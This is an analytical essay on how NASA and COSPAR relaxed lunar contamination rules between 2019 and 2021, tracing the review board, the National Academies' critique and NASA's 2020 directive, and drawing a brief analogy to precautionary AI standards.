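# The relaxation of planetary protection rules for the Moon, and what it suggests about precautionary AI standards

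## The Moon's contamination rules before 2019

Planetary protection is the practice of avoiding harmful biological or organic contamination of other worlds by spacecraft, and of Earth by returning spacecraft. Contamination of other worlds, called forward contamination, can interfere with science. Microbes, or carbon compounds from plastics, glues and fuel, could spoil the evidence from which researchers hope to learn how life began, and a chemist might mistake traces of a lander for material native to the landing site. Samples brought back from an unexplored world could also endanger life on Earth, and nobody can rule this out in advance.

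Scientists began to press for rules in the late 1950s, before anyone had observed harm of either kind. A rule made before the harm it guards against is anticipatory. Much of what governments and companies have adopted for advanced AI is also anticipatory, at least where it concerns catastrophes, so older rules are worth studying to see how such rules hold up. The Moon's rules are a well-documented case. Between 2019 and 2021, NASA and the international Committee on Space Research (COSPAR) loosened the rules for most of the lunar surface while governments and companies were preparing to land there. In September 2026, NASA ordered a review of its rules for every world it explores.

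### A treaty duty and a voluntary standard

The legal basis for planetary protection is Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. States that have joined the treaty must conduct exploration of the Moon and other celestial bodies "so as to avoid their harmful contamination", and must also avoid "adverse changes in the environment of the Earth" from extraterrestrial matter. Where necessary, they "shall adopt appropriate measures for this purpose". The passage sets no numerical limits and lists no dangerous materials, so governments must look elsewhere to determine which contamination is harmful and which measures are appropriate. Under Article VI, states are also responsible for what their companies do in space, and must authorize and continually supervise them.

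Space agencies have mostly looked for guidance to COSPAR, which is older than the treaty. In 1958 the International Council of Scientific Unions set up an ad hoc committee on contamination because scientists feared that early missions would compromise later exploration. A year later it passed the task to the newly founded COSPAR, according to the policy text in the National Academies' *Planetary Protection for the Study of Lunar Volatiles* (2020), a study requested by NASA. Rummel and Kminek (2017) note that COSPAR has had an explicit policy since 1963, though for decades it consisted of a growing number of separate resolutions.

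The policy is not binding by itself, because COSPAR is an independent scientific body and no state has given it power to make law. COSPAR (2026) describes it as a voluntary and non-legally binding standard that guides compliance with the treaty. Lawyers call such an instrument soft law, and *Planetary Protection in the New Space Era* also classifies the policy this way. It becomes binding when an agency writes the categories into its own requirements, as NASA does for its projects, or into a contract with a partner. Those requirements and contracts don't cover a company that flies without NASA's involvement. The US government is still responsible for such a flight under Article VI, but the National Academies point to continuing uncertainty about how it can meet its planetary protection obligations in these cases.

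COSPAR's Panel on Planetary Protection, which maintains the standard, draws about half its members from space agencies, which must follow it, and half from independent science. The panel's mandate, as COSPAR published it in 2019, has two commitments that can conflict: policies must rest on current, peer-reviewed knowledge, and they should "enable the exploration and use of the solar system, not prohibit it".

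### Five categories

COSPAR sorts missions by where they go and what they do there. The table shows the categories as they stood in 2019. COSPAR has since extended Categories III and IV beyond Europa and Enceladus to icy worlds in general, unless a mission team can justify a lower category.

| Category | Missions | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| I | Any mission to a body of no direct interest for chemical evolution or the origin of life, such as Jupiter's moon Io | None |
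| II | Any mission to a body of interest where contamination has only a remote chance of spoiling later study, such as Venus, comets or the Moon | Documents only: a short plan, analyses before and after launch, and a report at the end of the mission; for the Moon, also an organic inventory |
| III | Flybys and orbiters where the chance is significant: Mars, Europa, Enceladus | Fuller documents, cleanroom assembly, a trajectory chosen to avoid accidental impact, and possibly a reduction in microbes aboard |
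| IV | Landers and probes to the same bodies | Detailed documents, microbe counts, an estimate of the probability of contamination, an organic inventory, and possibly partial sterilization |
| V | Missions that return to Earth | From the Moon or Venus, nothing beyond the duties of the outward trip; from Mars or Europa, strict containment of samples and unsterilized hardware |

The most sensitive body on a mission's route determines the mission's planetary protection category. NASA planetary protection officials Seasly and Benardini (2023) explain in *What You Need to Know about Planetary Protection Categorization for Your Mission* that an asteroid mission flying past Mars counts as Category III because of the flyby.

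For the Moon, the most important difference is between Categories II and IV. Under the current policy, a Mars lander in Category IV may carry at most 300,000 bacterial spores on its surfaces, and no more than 300 per square metre on average. Engineers have to clean the spacecraft, count the remaining spores and clean again if the count is too high. Category II has no spore limit, so a lunar lander could launch with any level of contamination as long as its builders filed the required documents.

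The most demanding of those papers was the organic inventory, a list of the carbon-based materials aboard in a total mass above 1 kilogram. A complete inventory also covered organic products that engines and life-support systems might release. Researchers who find an unexpected compound in lunar ice can use the inventory to check whether a spacecraft might have brought it, though the inventory does nothing to reduce contamination. This check is possible only if someone made the list at the time, and some past lunar missions have no inventory, according to the minutes of the December 2019 meeting of COSPAR's panel (COSPAR, 2020). The changes in 2020 and 2021 therefore removed useful paperwork and did not change the rules on sterilization.

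### Down after Apollo, up again in 2008

A NASA memo of December 1960 set out procedures for decontaminating and sterilizing lunar spacecraft. In September 1963, six years before anyone brought back a lunar sample, NASA dropped full sterilization in favour of cleanroom assembly and the use of spore-killing agents where appropriate. Seasly and Benardini (2024), in *Evolving, Enabling and Ensuring Safety of Terrestrial, Orbital and Planetary Environments*, list both steps in their history of the lunar rules but do not link the second to any new finding about the Moon.

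The next relaxation had a much firmer basis. NASA quarantined the Apollo 11 crew for 21 days in 1969 in case they had brought back something living. The rocks were very old and dry, and scientists concluded that the Moon was sterile. NASA ended the quarantine from Apollo 15 onward, and in 1983 COSPAR put the Moon in what is now Category I, with no requirements for outbound missions and no restrictions on returning samples. Researchers still valued the Moon as a record of how the material of the solar system had evolved, but they did not expect to learn anything about life from it.

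That view weakened in the 1990s as evidence emerged that there might be ice near the lunar poles. Some craters there have permanently shadowed floors, which act as cold traps where water and other volatile substances stay frozen, possibly for billions of years. In *Planetary Protection Categorization of Lunar Missions* (2020), Carlé Pieters, a planetary scientist at Brown University, traces how the evidence built up. Radar observations from 1992 onward showed bright deposits in similar craters on Mercury. In 1994 the Clementine spacecraft bounced radio waves off the lunar south pole, and measurements from a single orbit hinted at ice there. In 1998 the neutron spectrometer on Lunar Prospector detected extra hydrogen at both poles, which, according to *Back to the Moon* (2012), many scientists interpreted as water ice on the shadowed crater floors. This evidence was all indirect, but if the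 ice was there, it might preserve a record of the compounds that comets and asteroids had delivered to the inner solar system, including some relevant to the chemistry that precedes life.

In 2004 COSPAR's panel took up the question of whether the shadowed areas near the poles needed protection, in the limited sense of mandatory record-keeping. In 2008 COSPAR answered yes and moved the Moon to Category II, because missions might disturb the polar volatile deposits. (Pieters dates the change to COSPAR's policy of October 2002. The later date is more likely, since the panel would have had little to ask in 2004 had the record-keeping already applied. In 2002 COSPAR gathered its scattered resolutions back into a single document, and later amendments to that document may explain the confusion.)

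NASA's advisers on planetary protection endorsed the new category in November 2008. Their chair, Ronald Atlas (2008), wrote in *Planetary Protection Subcommittee meeting, November 2008* that it called for documents and an inventory but "imposes no operational constraints". The only reason he gave was that contamination of the cold traps by human activities "should be documented".

COSPAR's concern was with deposits near the poles, which Seasly and Benardini place at latitudes of 70 degrees and above, but the rule covered the whole Moon. A lander bound for an equatorial plain had to file the same inventory as one bound for a shadowed crater. This may have been sensible caution, because little was known about how gases travel across the lunar surface, and whether exhaust released elsewhere can reach the polar ice later became a separate question. Still, someone could accept the science of 2008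 and argue that most of the Moon had never needed the rule.

In the decade after COSPAR made the rule, the case for keeping records of polar missions grew stronger as evidence mounted that the poles held something worth protecting. In 2009 NASA's LCROSS mission drove an impactor into a shadowed crater near the south pole, and a trailing spacecraft detected water and other volatiles in the debris. An American instrument on India's Chandrayaan-1 orbiter detected water or hydroxyl, a close chemical relative, spread thinly over wide areas of the surface. Pieters adds that in 2018 Li and colleagues used data from the same instrument to identify ice-bearing spots at the poles.

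### Who wanted to land there by 2019

The discovery of water at the Moon's poles gave scientists a reason to protect them, but it also gave others a reason to go there, because water found on the Moon doesn't have to be launched from Earth. A crew can drink it or take oxygen from it, and with enough electricity engineers can split it into hydrogen and oxygen for rocket propellant.

NASA had the most pressing timetable. A 2017 presidential directive had directed the agency to return to human exploration, and by the time COSPAR's panel met in December 2019, NASA had instructions to land a person at the lunar south pole by 2024, under what is now the Artemis programme. In 2018 it had also started buying rides to the Moon through Commercial Lunar Payload Services, under which companies build and fly their own landers and NASA pays them to carry its instruments. NASA was therefore the author of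 the American rules, a customer of the companies they affected, and an operator that had to follow them itself.

The companies planned to do more than work for NASA. According to the National Academies, they were exploring tourism and the use of lunar resources, and both companies and governments were particularly interested in the polar ice. Blue Origin and SpaceX took part in the December 2019 meeting. Blue Origin's representative, the planetary scientist Steve Squyres, described a lander that would put several tonnes on the surface, and said that the company took planetary protection very seriously. Other governments were also turning to the poles, including China, which was planning a series of south polar missions. The panel considered it somewhat urgent to settle any change to the lunar rules, because commercial providers would soon target the poles and needed to know what COSPAR expected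 of them.

Category II placed a real but small burden on these parties, as far as the minutes show. Lisa Pratt, who then ran planetary protection at NASA, told the panel that the category was awkward to apply to payloads from outside the United States. The first Artemis flight was to carry 13 small secondary satellites, and the managers of each had to account for its materials. NASA's remedy at that point was a one-page form with a broad list of materials under their commercial names. An inventory of this kind seems unlikely to stop a mission, or even delay one by much.

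Scientists also had a stake in the rules. Those who hoped to study the ice as a historical record wanted it undisturbed until they could sample it, but many of them needed landers to reach it, and a rule that made landing harder would have hindered their research too.

### Erosion and evidence-based revision

A rule can be loosened through erosion or through evidence-based revision. Erosion happens when a rule gives way to the interests of those it binds, without new evidence that the risk is smaller. Evidence-based revision happens when new knowledge of the risk justifies changing the rule, whether the change makes it looser or stricter. The lunar record before 2019 contains good examples of revision in both directions. The Apollo samples justified dropping the quarantine, and signs of ice justified requiring documentation again. The 1963 step is harder to classify.

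Seasly and Benardini present the history of the lunar rules as a series of revisions that demonstrate "the responsiveness of policy to scientific consensus". They know the record well, but they also work for NASA, whose decisions they are describing. NASA's advisers had raised a similar concern in 2008, when Atlas warned in a letter that passing planetary protection advice through NASA's science advisers created a potential conflict of interest with the agency's science and exploration programmes, one that "could undermine public trust". Atlas asked for a direct line to the NASA Administrator.

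A committee may still decide a question on the evidence, even if a launch date explains why it took up the question this year rather than in ten years. Loosening a rule without new evidence is also not always a surrender. If the rule was always broader than its purpose required, as the lunar rule arguably was, narrowing it corrects an old excess, even when the people who ask for the change stand to gain. Such a change doesn't fit either definition well, so someone has to examine which parts of the rule were removed.

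By 2019, the scientific case for contamination records was strongest at the Moon's poles, where the ice also most attracted agencies and companies. A revision that followed the evidence would have kept the polar rules and relaxed only those for the rest of the Moon, if any. Relaxing the polar rules would suggest that interest in the ice had eroded the standard. Keeping them would be a weaker sign that the revision followed the evidence, because an inventory costs so little that a company might not have thought the rule worth fighting.

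## NASA's 2019 Planetary Protection Independent Review Board

The Planetary Protection Independent Review Board proposed relaxing the lunar rules. NASA recruited its eleven members in 2019, and they finished their work in about three months. NASA set up the board in response to a 2018 National Academies report and a recommendation from the NASA Advisory Council, a group of outside advisers. Neither the report nor the recommendation included a proposal to divide the Moon into categories.

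### How the board came about

In February 2016 NASA's Science Mission Directorate, which runs the agency's robotic science missions, asked the National Academies to study how NASA and COSPAR develop planetary protection policy. The report, *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes*, was published in June 2018 with 27 findings and 17 recommendations. It covered only process and included no position on the substance of the rules, according to the National Academies' *Assessment of the Report of NASA's Planetary Protection Independent Review Board* (2020).

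The 2018 committee broadly supported the existing arrangement, in which the Outer Space Treaty is the legal foundation and COSPAR is the international forum. It directed most of its criticism at NASA. It wanted the agency to pay for more research, bring companies into the discussion, and re-establish an independent advisory body, a role that Atlas's subcommittee had filled in 2008. It also objected to NASA keeping its planetary protection office in the Science Mission Directorate, because the official who settled disputes about the rules was also responsible for the missions that had to follow them. NASA was already moving the office to its safety organization.

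The committee also identified what it called a regulatory gap. The treaty obliges the United States to supervise its companies in space, but no federal agency had jurisdiction over what they did after launch. The committee asked Congress to give an agency that power. It did not think the rules themselves were a heavy burden on companies, since most private missions needed only documents and an organic inventory, and only missions to Mars raised serious concerns.

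On 15 November 2018 NASA's Administrator, Jim Bridenstine, approved the terms of reference for a new Regulatory and Policy Committee under the NASA Advisory Council, whose work was meant "to catalyze America's civil space economy". The committee first met the next day, discussed COSPAR, and adopted two findings and two recommendations, which the full Council considered in December. The Council then recommended that NASA set up a task force of experts from industry, science and government to write a detailed American policy that would "properly balance" protection against harmful contamination with the scientific, social and economic benefits of space missions. The Council wrote that COSPAR's rules were "becoming obsolete". It said they would have a "chilling effect" on robotic, human and private missions if NASA adopted them without revision, but it did not name any mission that the rules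 had stopped or delayed.

NASA accepted the Council's recommendation, but the board it announced on 23 April 2019 was temporary and would only assess COSPAR's guidelines and suggest updates. The National Academies had wanted a permanent advisory body, and the Council had wanted a task force that would write policy. Thomas Zurbuchen, the head of the Science Mission Directorate, chartered the board and asked it to consider Mars sample return, private robotic missions, human missions to Mars, and the icy moons of the outer planets. He did not list the Moon separately, though some private robotic missions at the time were lunar landers.

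### Three months of work

The board held its first conference call on 28 June 2019 and completed its review in late September, after four in-person meetings and weekly calls. The charter estimated the work at three to four hours a week for each member, plus travel. Members heard from NASA officials, scientists, lawyers, congressional staff and companies, and they toured facilities at SpaceX and Lockheed Martin. NASA published their report in October (NASA, 2019) with a cover letter in which the board conceded that its time and resources had allowed it to examine the subject only "at a top level".

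The charter called for a "non-consensus" report, so the members did not have to agree. The board nevertheless stated that its members agreed on everything in the report, and no member recorded a dissent.

The board's official list has eleven members, plus Jens Feeley, a NASA official who managed the review ex officio. The chair, the planetary scientist Alan Stern, put the number at "a dozen" in his summary slides, *NASA Planetary Protection Independent Review Board (PPIRB) & Report*, and may have been counting Feeley.

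| Type of employer | Members |
|---|---|
| Companies | Edward Bierhaus (Lockheed Martin), Erika Wagner (Blue Origin), Paul Wooster (SpaceX) |
| Trade association | Tommy Sanford (Commercial Spaceflight Federation) |
| Universities | Wendy Calvin (Nevada, Reno), Christopher House (Pennsylvania State), Andrew Westphal (California, Berkeley) |
| Non-profit research institutes | Alan Stern, chair (Southwest Research Institute), Amanda Hendrix (Planetary Science Institute), Hernan Lorenzi (J. Craig Venter Institute) |
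| NASA laboratory | Charles Whetsel (Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which Caltech runs for NASA) |

Four of the eleven therefore came from industry, three from companies and one from an association that represents them.

### The proposal for the Moon

The board made 34 findings and 43 recommendations, and marked as major those it considered most urgent and important. One major recommendation was that NASA "should study how much of the Moon's surface and subsurface could be designated ...".

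The board asked for a study, but it made clear what it expected the study to find. It wrote that lunar researchers were generally not concerned with "the origin of life or its building blocks", and that most places on or inside the Moon had no bearing on those subjects. The exceptions were places "where ice is known to exist near the lunar poles", which "could remain Category II". The board expected that assigning different categories to different places could "significantly simplify and enhance exploration opportunities" for governments and companies. It based this proposal on a general principle, also among its major findings, that categories should become more detailed as scientists learn more about a body.

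The board offered no other evidence for its lunar proposal. It cited no lunar research, though it cited four papers in support of a similar proposal for Mars. No session on the agendas for its in-person meetings had a title about lunar science, though members also heard speakers by telephone. The planetary scientists on the board would have known that the Apollo rocks were dry and that the evidence for ice came from the poles. The board's claim about most of the Moon was plausible, but the board did not show how it had tested that claim.

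NASA would still have to decide where to draw the boundary, how to treat ground where ice was likely but unconfirmed, and whether material released at one site could travel to another. The phrase "known to exist" could greatly narrow the rule's coverage. By 2019 researchers had identified ice at particular spots near the poles, and a rule covering only those spots would leave out cold traps that nobody had examined closely.

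The board's glossary also defined forward contamination more narrowly than COSPAR did, as the delivery of "terrestrial biology" to other worlds. The board advised NASA to explain publicly that the agency's policy focused on biological contamination. COSPAR's policy also covers organic contamination, which is the main concern on the Moon. Under the board's definition, NASA would have had little reason to ask for an organic inventory anywhere on the Moon, including the poles.

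### Companies, NASA's authority and COSPAR

The board wrote at much greater length about commercial missions. It described the American private space sector as vibrant and highly capable, and argued that companies' plans to land cargo and people on the Moon and Mars should inform any update of the rules. It also said that planetary protection policy should recognize that NASA and the country aim to encourage private missions. In support, it cited the 1958 law that created NASA and the 2010 National Space Policy, which directs agencies to minimize the regulatory burden on commercial space activities.

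Several of its recommendations concerned flights without significant NASA involvement:

- NASA should work with the administration, Congress and companies to enable these flights.
- It should also help identify a federal agency to regulate them, under a framework that takes account of exploration, science, commerce and national security.
- The government should authorize and supervise private missions in a transparent, timely and predictable way, and keep their costs down where possible.
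- The United States should continue to encourage international forums on planetary protection to include companies.

The board thought the government could improve launch and re-entry licensing to relieve administrative burdens and address "misperceptions of legal uncertainty". It found that unclear requirements were holding back private exploration, and said NASA should share its expertise and tools with newcomers and simplify compliance for very cheap spacecraft such as CubeSats, which are built from small standard units. It cited the undeclared tardigrades on the Israeli lander Beresheet to argue that launch companies cannot verify the biological content of every payload. It wanted sanctions for anyone who hides such material, rather than extra checks on everyone else.

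NASA is not a regulator, but the board thought the agency could probably influence American missions it does not run by making compliance with planetary protection rules a condition of eligibility for NASA business or support. Companies that hope to sell lunar services to NASA would then have good reason to comply. The board warned, however, that NASA might lose opportunities to collaborate with companies if it used this influence too aggressively, and recommended that officials above the planetary protection office review any policy on using it. It also asked NASA to clarify its authority over flights that are mainly private but have some NASA involvement. Some NASA contracts and its Space Act agreements, a flexible form of partnership, already require partners to follow NASA's rules and, through them, COSPAR's. The board asked NASA to review these terms and simplify compliance where possible.

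The board acknowledged that COSPAR's guidelines were an internationally recognized voluntary standard, and that countries had used them to show compliance with Article IX of the treaty. It added that other mechanisms existed that "may be more appropriate". It said that whenever the United States changed its rules, it should work with the United Nations Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS) to explain the changes and encourage other countries to take up the same issues. The board found no consensus on how and when the treaty is legally relevant to non-governmental entities, and no well-defined process for getting the board's recommendations into COSPAR's guidelines once NASA had accepted them.

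The board also found that some people misunderstood the purpose of planetary protection. They believed COSPAR's policy was meant to protect possible alien life from competition with Earth's microbes, and therefore thought it conflicted with human exploration. The board asked NASA to correct this impression and adopt a standard glossary.

### The case that the rules were dated and costly

The board argued that parts of the rules dated from Viking, NASA's Mars landers of the 1970s. Engineers still measured a spacecraft's cleanliness by counting spores, although genomic tools could give them better information about the organisms on it. Missions to Jupiter's moon Europa had to deliver less than one viable organism to the water beneath its ice. The board wrote that such requirements "have driven a great deal of costly and sometimes questionable effort" and often led to waivers. NASA officials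 had also added requirements late in some projects, which was expensive. A crewed mission to Mars probably could not meet the existing rules for returning to Earth.

NASA's leaders made the same case in public. Zurbuchen told reporters in October 2019 that the guidelines were "in urgent need of updating", as Cartier (2019) reported in *Protecting Potential Life at the Cost of Exploration*. That month, Bridenstine said NASA wanted to be a good steward of Mars, but "we do not want to be constrained as to what we do there", according to NASA Watch's *NASA's Planetary Protection Review Addresses Changing Reality of Space Exploration*.

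Independent reviews supported some of this criticism. The 2018 committee had found that NASA's planetary protection officer issued important requirements informally, by letter, email and word of mouth, contrary to the agency's normal engineering practice. The National Academies agreed in 2020 that some requirements had been unrealistically demanding and costly.

But the board's examples came mainly from Mars and Europa. Lunar landers did not have to meet a spore limit or protect a subsurface ocean. The board thought compliance costs threatened cheap missions, particularly "those missions beyond PP Category II", and lunar missions were in Category II. It gave no figure for the cost of a lunar inventory. Its evidence that planetary protection had become expensive therefore did little to support the lunar proposal, which depended much more on the claim that we can learn nothing about the origin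 of life from most of the Moon.

### The National Academies' assessment

A new National Academies committee reviewed the board's work at Zurbuchen's request, mainly by comparing the board's 77 findings and recommendations with the 2018 report. It found most of them consistent with that report. Its main criticism was that the board had given "little or no supporting evidence, information, or narrative explanations" for most of them, which made the board's reasoning difficult to understand or assess. In some cases the committee had to ask Stern what the board had meant.

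The committee wrote that the Category II requirements for lunar missions did not "at first blush, seem onerous", because even a student team building a CubeSat would have an equipment list and a simple project plan that came close to meeting them. But missions might also have to provide trajectory calculations, landing-site analyses and assessments before and after launch, and a small team might not be able to afford all of these. Stern told the committee that the board had sensed that even the simplest spacecraft might face a minimum cost. The committee did not have time to verify this and suggested that NASA study it.

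It also gave a broader account of the Moon's scientific value than the board had. Scientists have called the Moon a "witness plate" because it preserves a record of about four billion years of impacts, while Earth has lost most of its own. This record bears directly on the conditions in which life arose on Earth, the committee wrote, and shadowed craters may also record the arrival of water and other volatiles. This is hard to reconcile with the board's statement that most of the Moon is irrelevant to the origin of life. A dry plain can preserve evidence about early impacts, though spacecraft materials are much less likely to spoil that evidence than to confuse a search for organic compounds in ice.

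The committee nevertheless agreed that NASA and lunar scientists should study whether some landings could be in Category I. It argued, partly on practical grounds, that once people were living on the Moon and mining its soil with heavy machinery, it would be "essentially impossible" to list all the organic materials above 1 kilogram. It thought this would justify Category I for landings in regions that scientists had already explored and evaluated. The scientific argument rests on that prior evaluation, because the difficulty of keeping an inventory does not show that contamination would do less harm.

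The committee proposed that an expert group review the data from Apollo and later missions to decide which regions qualified. It said missions that touched the polar ice should remain at least in Category II until scientists had determined the ice's composition and assessed its importance for astrobiology. The committee also corrected the terminology, since planetary protection categories apply to missions, not areas of ground.

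**Companies and the law.** The committee agreed with the board that regulation should be clear and predictable, that companies should help make policy, and that a federal agency should have authority over private missions. But it considered the legal problem real, whereas the board had written of "misperceptions". In a December 2019 call, Stern confirmed that the issues the board had raised were equivalent to the regulatory gap described in the 2018 report.

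The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses launches and re-entries, told the committee that it had enough authority to review planetary protection for private flights. According to the National Academies, the FAA could apparently still reject NASA's advice, so applicants would not know in advance which standards the agency would apply. The FAA's assurance also did not settle who would supervise a spacecraft after launch. The committee questioned the board's call for sanctions on people who hide biological material, because it was unclear which legal requirement the Beresheet customer had broken or what penalty the government could impose.

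The board had asked NASA to clarify its policy on private flights with some NASA involvement, but the committee found that the policy was already clear. Under it, NASA could provide money, hardware or services only to partners that followed rules generally consistent with COSPAR's. The committee added that contracts should hold companies to requirements at least as rigorous as those for NASA's own staff. It noted only that the 2018 report had not discussed the more ambitious idea of tying future NASA business to a company's conduct on unrelated flights.

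One of the clearest disagreements between the board and the committee was over COSPAR. Stern explained that the board's "more appropriate" mechanism was COPUOS, and the committee understood this as a suggestion that the United States move its international work on planetary protection there. The board had given no reasons for such a move. COPUOS had not been directly involved in planetary protection since the late 1950s, and in 2017 it had named COSPAR as the appropriate authority. The move could also defeat one of the board's other aims, because intergovernmental bodies typically do not allow companies to take part directly.

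The committee also disagreed that NASA lacked a defined process for bringing changes to COSPAR. It wrote that one had existed for decades, though few people outside the field understood it. The committee considered the treaty's text clear and said the uncertainty was in American law, which had to apply the treaty's obligations to companies.

The board had argued that NASA should reconsider the risk from Martian samples because meteorites from Mars have been landing on Earth for billions of years. The committee was not persuaded, because most of those meteorites are tough volcanic rocks that survived a violent journey, while the samples most likely to contain signs of life would come from rock altered by water. The board had also claimed that scientists could readily distinguish any life in Europa's ocean from Earth microbes. The committee replied that even if they could, the treaty would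 still require states to avoid harmful contamination.

Both the board and the committee wanted NASA to review its rules more often, set requirements early in a project, and let engineers choose how to meet them. The committee's main recommendation on process was to replace occasional reviews with a permanent, independent advisory body that included everyone with a stake in the policy. It thought this would provide the transparency that some people had found lacking in earlier reviews. The board had also asked for a standing forum, but wanted it to handle the "resolution" of issues. The committee pointed out that the government makes final policy decisions.

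### Who sat on the board

Critics of the board can point to its membership, since four of the eleven members worked for companies that build spacecraft or for an association that represents them. Blue Origin and SpaceX planned to land on the Moon, so they stood to benefit from simpler rules there. Whetsel's laboratory was building missions to Mars and Europa that had to meet some of the strictest requirements. Michael Gold of Maxar, a space technology company, presented the Advisory Council's recommendation at the first meeting.

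The board's independence from NASA is also open to question. NASA recruited its members and reviewed its draft, although the board wrote that this review covered only scope and clarity. The board then reported to the Science Mission Directorate, which has to follow planetary protection rules on its own missions. The 2018 committee had seen a conflict of interest when that directorate housed the planetary protection office.

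The main defense of the board's membership is that it needed people from industry. The Advisory Council had asked for them, and the 2018 committee had warned that policy would run into difficulty if companies had no part in making it, because they have to understand and accept the rules. Engineers who have had to comply with a requirement also know things about its cost that outside scientists may not. The industry members were a minority, and the seven others recorded no dissent. The National Academies reprinted the membership list without comment and endorsed most of the board's conclusions and the idea of a lunar study.

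These are good reasons to consult companies, but they do not show that companies needed seats on the board. Industry representatives could have given evidence without deciding the board's conclusions. The board seems to have seen itself as a meeting of interested parties, since it recommended that NASA repeat the exercise at least twice a decade with "representatives of all major stakeholder communities". Such a body can be useful, but calling it "independent" is misleading.

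The board gave very little reasoning for its lunar proposal, so readers who want to know whether its membership shaped the outcome have to rely largely on what NASA and COSPAR did afterwards.

In its cover letter, NASA called the report "a first step" and put Pratt, its planetary protection officer, and Lori Glaze, the head of its planetary science division, in charge of acting on it. In November 2019 Pratt gave the National Academies' committee a presentation titled *Planetary Protection for the Future: Ensuring Science and Enabling Commerce*. NASA issued its directive on the Moon in July 2020.

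## NASA's July 2020 directive for the Moon

Jim Bridenstine announced NASA's new rules for the Moon on 9 July 2020, at an online event run by Moon Dialogs, a discussion series on how governments and companies should coordinate on the lunar surface. NASA issued the rules as Interim Directive 8715.128, which was due to expire after a year. NASA uses interim directives to make immediate, temporary changes to its requirements.

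Since 2008, every lunar mission had been in Category II, wherever it landed. Under the directive, NASA divided missions into two classes by destination and dropped all its planetary protection requirements for about 99% of the lunar surface.

### Classes I-L and II-L

Category I-L covered places that were "not of direct interest for understanding the process of chemical evolution" or where contamination from Earth would not jeopardize exploration. Missions to these places had no planetary protection requirements. Category II-L covered places of significant interest for understanding chemical evolution, where there was only a remote chance that biological contamination could compromise later research. Missions there had to report the biological materials they carried.

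The National Academies reprinted both definitions in their 2020 report on lunar volatiles. NASA had taken the wording almost unchanged from the ordinary Categories I and II, but it made an important addition to the definition of II-L, inserting the word "biological" before "contamination".

NASA put all lunar missions in Category I-L except those going to permanently shadowed regions, the Apollo landing sites or other historic sites. Press accounts differed on how NASA had defined the shadowed regions. SpaceNews reported that the protected zone was everything north of 86°N and south of 79°S, while SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Issues Interim Modernized Planetary Protection Guidelines* described it as the permanently shadowed areas at the poles. These areas differ because some ground near the poles is in sunlight for much of the year, and some shadowed craters lie farther from the poles.

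The National Academies' summary, which cites the directive's pages, resolves the disagreement. It gives the first exception as locations with permanently shadowed regions, "i.e., areas south of 79°S and areas north of 86°N". NASA wanted to protect shadowed ground but defined it by latitude. A lander on a sunlit ridge at 85°S was therefore in Category II-L, while one in a shadowed crater at 75°S was in Category I-L. A latitude limit is easy for a mission team to apply, but the National Academies noted that some permanently shadowed regions lie outside these limits. The directive therefore left some cold traps with no protection.

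Seasly and Benardini calculate that the two polar caps make up 1.04% of the lunar surface, about 348,000 square kilometres in the south and 46,000 in the north. They say the limits are based on data from NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter.

### Three landers before and after

Three hypothetical robotic landers of the same design, all funded by NASA, illustrate the directive's effect. Before July 2020, their teams would have filed the same paperwork.

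| Landing site | Before the directive | Under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| A plain at mid-latitude | Category II: a plan and reports, a list of organic materials above 1 kilogram in total, and the organic products that engines might release | Category I-L: nothing |
| Near an Apollo site | The same | Category II-L: an inventory of biological materials, living and dead, in the hardware and payloads |
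| A crater near the south pole, inside the latitude limit | The same | Category II-L: the same biological inventory |

NASA also required crewed landing missions in Category II-L to list how much biological waste would stay on the Moon and what the crew had done with it.

The mid-latitude lander got the result that the review board had expected a study to produce. The change for the polar lander is more surprising, because NASA kept the polar regions in a protected class but dropped the record that had been the purpose of that class. The lander's team had to report any microbes aboard, but no longer had to list the plastics, adhesives and exhaust products that could confuse a chemist studying the ice.

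The review board's purely biological definition of forward contamination probably explains this. NASA (2020) likewise described the directive as addressing "forward terrestrial biological contamination". Dead cells are organic matter, so the new inventory would have included some of what the old one did, but a lander's cells weigh very little compared with its plastics and propellant. Later in 2020, the National Academies' committee on planetary protection concluded that inventories of biological materials on lunar spacecraft were "unimportant for planetary protection purposes".

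Press coverage made the change harder to notice. SpaceNews described the old Category II as a requirement to document biological materials, which made the new inventory sound like a continuation of the old one. Axios' *NASA changes rules to protect Moon, Mars from contamination* (2020) reported that the remaining Category II sites had "even a small probability of supporting life", but the chemistry of the ice is worth protecting even if nothing lives in it.

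### The Apollo and historic sites

NASA included the historic sites mainly to protect biological material left by the Apollo crews, according to SpaceNews. The crews left bags of their waste, and any microbes in them have been exposed to lunar conditions for half a century. Biologists could study the bags to learn how long Earth organisms, or their remains, last on the Moon. To interpret the results, they would need to know which organisms later visitors had brought. A biological inventory would help with that, so requiring one made more sense at an Apollo site than in a polar crater.

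Still, the clause did not fit the rest of the directive well. NASA had defined Category II-L as covering places of interest to the study of chemical evolution, but the Apollo sites are on dry ground far from the polar ice. Material left by astronauts also cannot be the reason for protecting any historic site where only robotic spacecraft had landed. The National Academies wrote that the clause departed from the "traditional, narrow focus" of planetary protection on contamination.

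Preserving the sites for their own sake may have been part of the motive, and participants at the July event discussed them in those terms. Moon Dialogs' *Planetary Protection and Lunar Activities* (2020), the organizers' account of the event, records questions about whether the sites could attract tourists and whether researchers could use the old hardware to study how materials age in space. But an inventory is a poor tool for preservation, because it would not stop a lander from touching down beside an Apollo descent stage and blasting it with dust.

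The clause ended when NASA replaced the directive in 2021. The new document does not mention historic sites.

### NASA's reasons

Bridenstine's scientific argument was that some parts of the Moon "need to be protected more than other parts", so NASA should stop treating them all alike. In a press release that SpaceNews reprinted, Thomas Zurbuchen, NASA's head of science, similarly said NASA was enabling "sustainable exploration of the Moon" while safeguarding future science in the permanently shadowed regions, which he said had "immense scientific value".

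According to Moon Dialogs, Bridenstine also said that NASA's views had begun to shift in 2009, after the discovery of hundreds of millions of tons of water ice, and that the Moon had then entered Category II. But COSPAR had put the Moon in that category in 2008, when the evidence for ice was still indirect, so the old rule was more precautionary than his account suggested.

His other reasons concerned the people who wanted to use the Moon. He said NASA had to balance the interests of scientists, human exploration and commerce, as the review board had recommended. In the press release he also said that NASA's regulations should "remain synchronized with our capabilities and plans". He was speaking mainly about Mars, but the principle would apply equally to the Moon. Its weakness is that an agency following it strictly would change its rules whenever its plans changed, even if it had learned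 nothing new about the risk.

Alan Stern, who had chaired the review board, said at the same event that planetary protection had not had a thorough reassessment in "something like 40 years". This is a fair complaint about some of the rules for Mars, but not about those for the Moon, whose category COSPAR had changed twice in that time.

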